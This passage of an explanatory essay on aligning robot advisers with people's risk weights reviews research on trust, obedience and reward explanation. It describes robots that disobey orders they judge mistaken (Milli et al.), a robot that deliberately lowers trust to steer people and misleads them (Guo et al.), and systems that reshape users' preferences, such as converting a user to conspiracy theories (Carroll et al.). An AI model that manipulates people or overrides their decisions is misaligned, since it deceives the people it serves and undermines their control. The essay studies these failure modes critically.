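The best reason to adopt the searcher's weight is that the searcher gets hurt if the advice is too bold and also makes the final decision. Advice based on someone else's priorities either exposes the searcher to a risk they wouldn't have chosen or gets ignored. The Michigan students, for example, trusted the adaptive robot most when the robots started with no information about them.

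But a weight that suits the person can still be bad for the mission. A searcher with a health weight of 0.95 wants the armoured robot almost everywhere. In the Michigan missions, deploying it 40 times would take 10 of the 25 minutes, while using it only at the 23 buildings with a gunman would take less than six. Bhat and colleagues therefore suggest that fully aligning the robot with an extremely risk-averse person may reduce both performance and trust. Their simulations measured only trust, so the claim about performance is still a conjecture.

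A fixed weight can represent people outside the mission, such as residents waiting for the town to be safe. The designer can also test it in advance, and nobody can shift it by behaving strategically. However, the adviser in the search mission can only persuade the searcher. If its weight is far from the searcher's, the searcher stops trusting it and decides alone, which leaves the residents' interests unprotected anyway.

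A simple version of the middle ground that Bhat and colleagues suggest gives the person a share $m$ of the say:

$$w = (1-m)\,w_{\text{robot}} + m\,w_{\text{person}}.$$

Suppose the robot's own weight is 0.5, the person's is 0.95 and $m$ is one half. The combined weight is 0.725, so the robot recommends protection when the chance of a threat is above 0.38. At a building where the drone reports a 0.1 chance of a threat, a robot that had adopted the person's weight would recommend protection, and nine times out of ten the advice would look overcautious afterwards. The combining robot recommends going in without protection, and it earns more trust because this looks right nine times out of ten. But its advice is worse by the person's own weight, because it loses 0.95 points on average instead of 0.5.

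A compromise between two weights may not produce a compromise in behaviour either. Because the drone's reports clustered around 0.1 and 0.9, quite different weights often lead to the same advice. If the robot's weight is 0.5 and the person's is 0.8, moving the robot's weight a tenth of the way towards the person's has the same effect at these sites as moving it all the way. Someone also has to choose $m$, which again raises the question of whose weights the robot should act on.

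### Serving a person without obeying them

A robot that adopts someone's weights may still have reason not to do what they say. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a person who knows their own reward weights and orders a robot to take an action at each step. The person is noisy-rational, so some orders are mistakes. The robot infers the weights from the orders and can carry out a different action. Milli and colleagues define its autonomy advantage as

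$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\big],$$

where $R$ uses the person's true weights. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero.

Suppose the searcher could only order the armoured robot to come or stay away, and the armoured robot could refuse. The searcher has a health weight of 0.7 and a rationality coefficient of 1, and the chance of a threat is 0.6. They order the armoured robot to come 77% of the time. An armoured robot that obeys loses an average of 3.28 points per site, while one that knows the weight and always comes loses 3, or 0.28 fewer.

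Milli and colleagues study a robot that faces a series of independent tasks and chooses the best action for the posterior mean of the person's weights. They prove that if its model is correct, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. As the first robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best by the person's own weights. The more mistakes a person makes, the more this robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns the person's weights.

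A wrong model can reverse this result. Suppose the armoured robot correctly estimates a health weight of 0.8 but doesn't know that the searcher counts frightening the residents as a loss of 2 points. At an occupied building with a threat chance of 0.4, it calculates that coming loses 2 points and staying away loses 3.2, so it comes whatever the searcher orders. With the residents' fright included, coming loses 4 points. The searcher would have ordered it to stay away 69% of the time, so obeying would have lost 3.45 points on average.

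Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 10 actions and 10 features. Robots that lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the always-obedient robot. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include more of them.

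They also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. The method uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that makes the orders most probable, without any prior. After a single order, a robot using this estimate obeys if any set of weights could make that order the best choice. The robot obeys for a trial period, estimates the weights from each order separately, and checks whether those weights would lead it to take the ordered action. If they often wouldn't, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. With a trial of 10 orders, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

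This test wouldn't work in the search mission. There are only two actions, and at any uncertain site each is justified by some health weight between 0 and 1. The armoured robot would pass the test every time, even if it didn't know that the searcher cared about the residents.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience while their models are unreliable. The search mission already favours obedience, because the adviser can try to change the searcher's mind but can't overrule them.

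### Knowing someone's weights and pursuing others

The non-adaptive learner's predictions help it plan, but they also let it choose advice for its effect on the person.

In an extreme case, Guo and colleagues simulated a robot that misleads people who do the opposite of advice they distrust. The robot has as much control over these people when their trust is very low as when it is very high. A failure lowers trust twice as much as a success raises it, so the robot gains control faster by losing trust. When trust is near the midpoint, the robot therefore tends to lower it.

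How well this strategy works depends on how people actually respond. The table gives average results over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.33.

| What the robot assumes distrustful people do | What they really do | Mission reward | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of its advice | The opposite of its advice | −768 | 0.22 |
| The opposite of its advice | Decide for themselves | −809 | 0.22 |
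| Decide for themselves | The opposite of its advice | −878 | 0.48 |
| Decide for themselves | Decide for themselves | −711 | 0.48 |

Manipulation raises the mission reward by 110 points with people who do the opposite of advice they distrust, but lowers it by 98 points with people who just ignore such advice. In both cases, trust ends at less than half the level it would reach without manipulation.

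Guo and colleagues' remedy is a bonus for gaining trust, worth about 30 points at the first of the 15 sites but only 0.04 at the last. Among people who do the opposite of the robot's advice when they distrust it, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 and lowered the mission reward from −768 to −833. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus barely lowered the reward. But at the last site the robot still gave distrustful people the opposite of its real advice, because there were no later sites where their trust would matter.

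Opposite advice doesn't work in Bhat and colleagues' newer model, but they claim to have removed the manipulation problem only for partners whose values are aligned, because trust is worth much more to a robot whose weights differ from the person's.

Let $q$ be the probability that the person would choose the recommended action without advice, and let $g$ be how much better that action is by the robot's weights. Raising trust from 0 to 1 then increases the robot's expected reward at that site by

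$$(1-q)\,g.$$

Suppose the robot's health weight is 0.8 and the chance of a threat is 0.6, so $g$ is 2.8 points. A person with the same weight would choose protection 94% of the time anyway, so their full trust is worth 0.16 points to the robot. A person with a weight of 0.6 would choose it 40% of the time, so their full trust is worth 1.68 points, about ten times as much.

The robot then has a good reason to give agreeable advice at sites where little is at stake and use the trust it gains at sites where more is at stake. It did this in the two-site example in the third section, where its advice at the first site suited the searcher's own weights, so the searcher would have had no reason to be suspicious. When the weights match, a small incentive to build trust this way remains because people judge advice by its outcome, but it can change the robot's advice only where the two options are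 almost equally good.

### Robots that change what people want

A robot that adopts the person's weights has the same goal as the person, but this removes its incentive to steer the person only if it can't change what the person wants.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change over time, partly in response to the robot's actions. In one of their examples, an AI system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100. If the system does it once, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who scores each further showing at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them makes a net gain from the third showing onwards, so it converts him.

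The searcher could face a less obvious version of this problem. A searcher with a health weight of 0.8 loses 2 points at every site where they use the armoured robot. If the adviser frightens them until their weight is 0.95, they lose only 0.5 points per site, because they mind the delay less. Over 20 such sites, the adviser's total rises by 30 points, although the searcher takes the same actions and spends the same time.

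Bhat and colleagues' adaptive learner wouldn't plan this, because its model treats the searcher's weight as fixed. A robot that tracks changes in the weight, as the previous section recommended, would be more capable of it. If the robot also learned what causes the changes, it could plan to bring them about, and if it scored each site by the searcher's weight at the time, it would have an incentive to do so.

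Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a robot and find a flaw in each. The table gives five of them.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The robot gains by making them easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | The robot can use any influence that ends in approval |
| The person's at the start | The robot resists later changes, even good ones |
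| The judgement they would have reached without the robot | The robot can't help them improve on it, and may still influence them badly |
| Every judgement they might come to hold | The robot may be allowed to do nothing |

A robot that acts only on a person's first judgement gains nothing from changing their later ones, but it can still harm the person. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

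The most cautious objective permits influence only if the result is at least as good as having no robot under every judgement the person might hold. For example, a searcher's weight could become either 0.3 or 0.8. At a threat chance of 0.6, the bolder version of the searcher wants to go in unprotected and the more cautious version wants protection, so any advice that changes the searcher's choice is worse for one of them. If the robot had to meet the condition at every site separately, it could advise only at sites where the threat chance is 0.25 or less.

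Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem either. It would stop a system from converting Bob, which takes three steps to yield a reward. But a system that considers only the next click would favor clickbait because it gets clicks, while one that looks further ahead would account for users losing trust in its recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues built these examples by hand and assumed that the system knows exactly how people's judgements change. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would fail with real people.

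Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose making influence on the person an explicit part of the robot's task. Their robot estimates the person's state of mind, including trust, expectations and comfort, and plans how its actions will change that state. It has one reward for progress on the task and another for the person's satisfaction. For example, it might work more slowly for a while to rebuild the person's trust.

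They warn that a robot that can improve someone's state of mind can use the same ability to manipulate that person, a problem they call influential inseparability. They reply that robots influence people anyway, and that designers can limit this influence only if they have modelled it. They suggest capping how fast a robot may change someone's trust, or penalising it for reducing the person's autonomy, but leave both to future work.

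The evidence for the proposal so far is a small pilot study. Students steered a four-legged robot around obstacles after being told to drive it either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions rated the robot's competence, and their ratings matched the instructions fairly well (a correlation of 0.69). So a robot's movements affect how capable it seems, which few people would doubt. The pilot didn't test whether a robot can change what people value, or whether any safeguard works.

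Tsoi and colleagues are right that ignoring influence doesn't prevent it, but rewarding a robot for satisfaction also gives it an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. A bonus for trust has a similar weakness. Under Bhat and colleagues' scoring rule, a robot advising someone with a health weight below 0.5 could collect the bonus at every site by recommending going in unprotected, even when a gunman is almost certainly inside. A cap on the speed of change would slow this strategy but not remove the incentive for it.

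### Telling the person what the robot wants

A robot can also keep its own weights and tell the person what they are. The person can then allow for them, as people do with an adviser whose priorities they know.

Suppose the adviser has better information about the threat than the drone's report, and the searcher's health weight is 0.7, so they want protection when the chance of a threat is above 0.43. If the adviser's weight is 0.55, its recommendation to use the armoured robot means that it puts the chance above 0.82, and the searcher should follow it. If the adviser's weight is 0.8, the same recommendation means only that it puts the chance above 0.25, so the searcher should also consider the drone's report. The searcher can't tell these cases apart without knowing the adviser's weight. This inference fails if the adviser chooses its advice to gain trust for later, so the adviser would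 have to disclose that as well as its weight.

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) describes two ways to explain a robot's reward function. One is to state the features and their weights or, if necessary, only the most important features or a few broader concepts that group them. With the simulation's penalties, an adviser with a weight of 0.8 could say that it counts an injury as four times as bad as a deployment. The other is to show what the robot would do. The same adviser could show that it recommends protection at a threat chance of 0.3 but not at 0.2.

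They also propose four tests of whether someone has understood:

- describe in their own words how the robot decides
- pick the features it uses from a list and weigh them
- predict which of several courses of action it would prefer
- carry out the task as the robot would want.

The last test scores a person by dividing the reward they achieve by the best possible reward, both calculated with the robot's weights. In the search mission, every reward is negative, so this ratio would rise as people did worse, and the test would need a different scale.

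Sanneman and Shah expect explanations of weights to work better in simple tasks and examples of behaviour in complex ones, but their 2021 paper contains only a plan to test this. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* describes such a comparison, covering a broad range of techniques in scenarios of varying complexity.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) suggests that showing people the parts of a reward may not be enough to help them understand an artificial agent. The experiment tested how well 124 non-experts understood an artificial player in a strategy game. One group got no explanation, one saw highlights of what the player was attending to, one saw bars showing how much of each type of reward it expected, and one saw both. Only the group that saw both understood the player significantly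 better than the group that got no explanation.

More detail also takes more effort to absorb. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) describes the balance with a formula. If $X$ is the full set of features, $Y$ is the reward and $Z$ is a simplified description of the features, the best description maximises

$$I(Y;Z)-\beta\, I(X;Z),$$

where $I$ measures shared information in bits. The first term is what the description conveys about the reward, and the second is how much detail about the features it contains. A larger $\beta$ favours a shorter description. With only health and time to weigh, the search mission hardly needs one, but a household robot with fifty features would.

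Disclosure can also support adoption, because a person who sees what the robot has inferred can correct it. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud et al., 2023), the robot explains the reward function it has learned, and a tester decides whether the explanation passes. If it fails, the robot offers alternatives and uses the responses to improve its estimate. Mahmud and colleagues report that this method was effective in five test domains.

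However, knowing the robot's weights doesn't settle a disagreement about them. A searcher who learns that the robot gives a delay as much weight as an injury may reject all its advice, including its warnings. Disclosing the weights leaves the decision with the searcher, which is the main reason to do it when only the searcher is at risk. It helps less when the weights protect residents whom the searcher is free to ignore.

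### Several people with different weights

When searchers work separately, the adviser can advise each one differently. This is impossible if they enter a building together and the armoured robot protects either both or neither. Suppose Ana's health weight is 0.55, Ben's is 0.9, and the chance of a threat is 0.5.

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the armoured robot | −4.50 | −1.00 | −5.50 |
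| Without it | −2.75 | −4.50 | −7.25 |

An adviser that adds up their rewards is in effect acting on their average weight of 0.725. It recommends the armoured robot, although Ana would rather go in without it.

If the adviser learns their weights by watching them, Ana can change its recommendation by pretending to be bolder than she is. Going in alone and unprotected at a threat chance of 0.9 leaves her only 0.45 points worse off than using protection, whereas Ben would be 7.1 points worse off doing the same. If choices like this lead the adviser to infer a weight of 0.2 for Ana, the average falls to 0.55, and the adviser stops recommending protection at any threat chance below 0.82. Ana then gains 1.75 points at every shared site like the one in the table, and Ben loses 3.5.

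The adviser could ask for a vote at each site instead. With only two options and a simple majority, nobody gains by voting against their preference. But a vote doesn't measure how much each person stands to lose. Suppose two searchers each have a weight of 0.55, a third has a weight of 0.95, and the chance of a threat is 0.7. The majority votes to go in unprotected, which leaves each of those two 0.65 points better off and the third 6.15 points worse off.

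Carroll and colleagues note that combining several people's preferences resembles combining one person's preferences at different times. Theorists have proved that group decisions cannot meet certain reasonable demands all at once, yet groups still make decisions their members can accept. Carroll and colleagues hope robots can likewise find acceptable tradeoffs without a perfect definition of the best one.

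Adding up rewards also treats one of Ana's points as equal to one of Ben's. No amount of data about their choices can show whether this is right, because choices don't reveal how strongly a person cares overall. The health and time weights add up to 1 for everyone only by the model's convention. If Ben cares twice as much as Ana about both injuries and delays, his losses should count double, and the combined weight rises from 0.725 to 0.78. The designer has to decide how to compare them, and that decision helps determine who gets protected.
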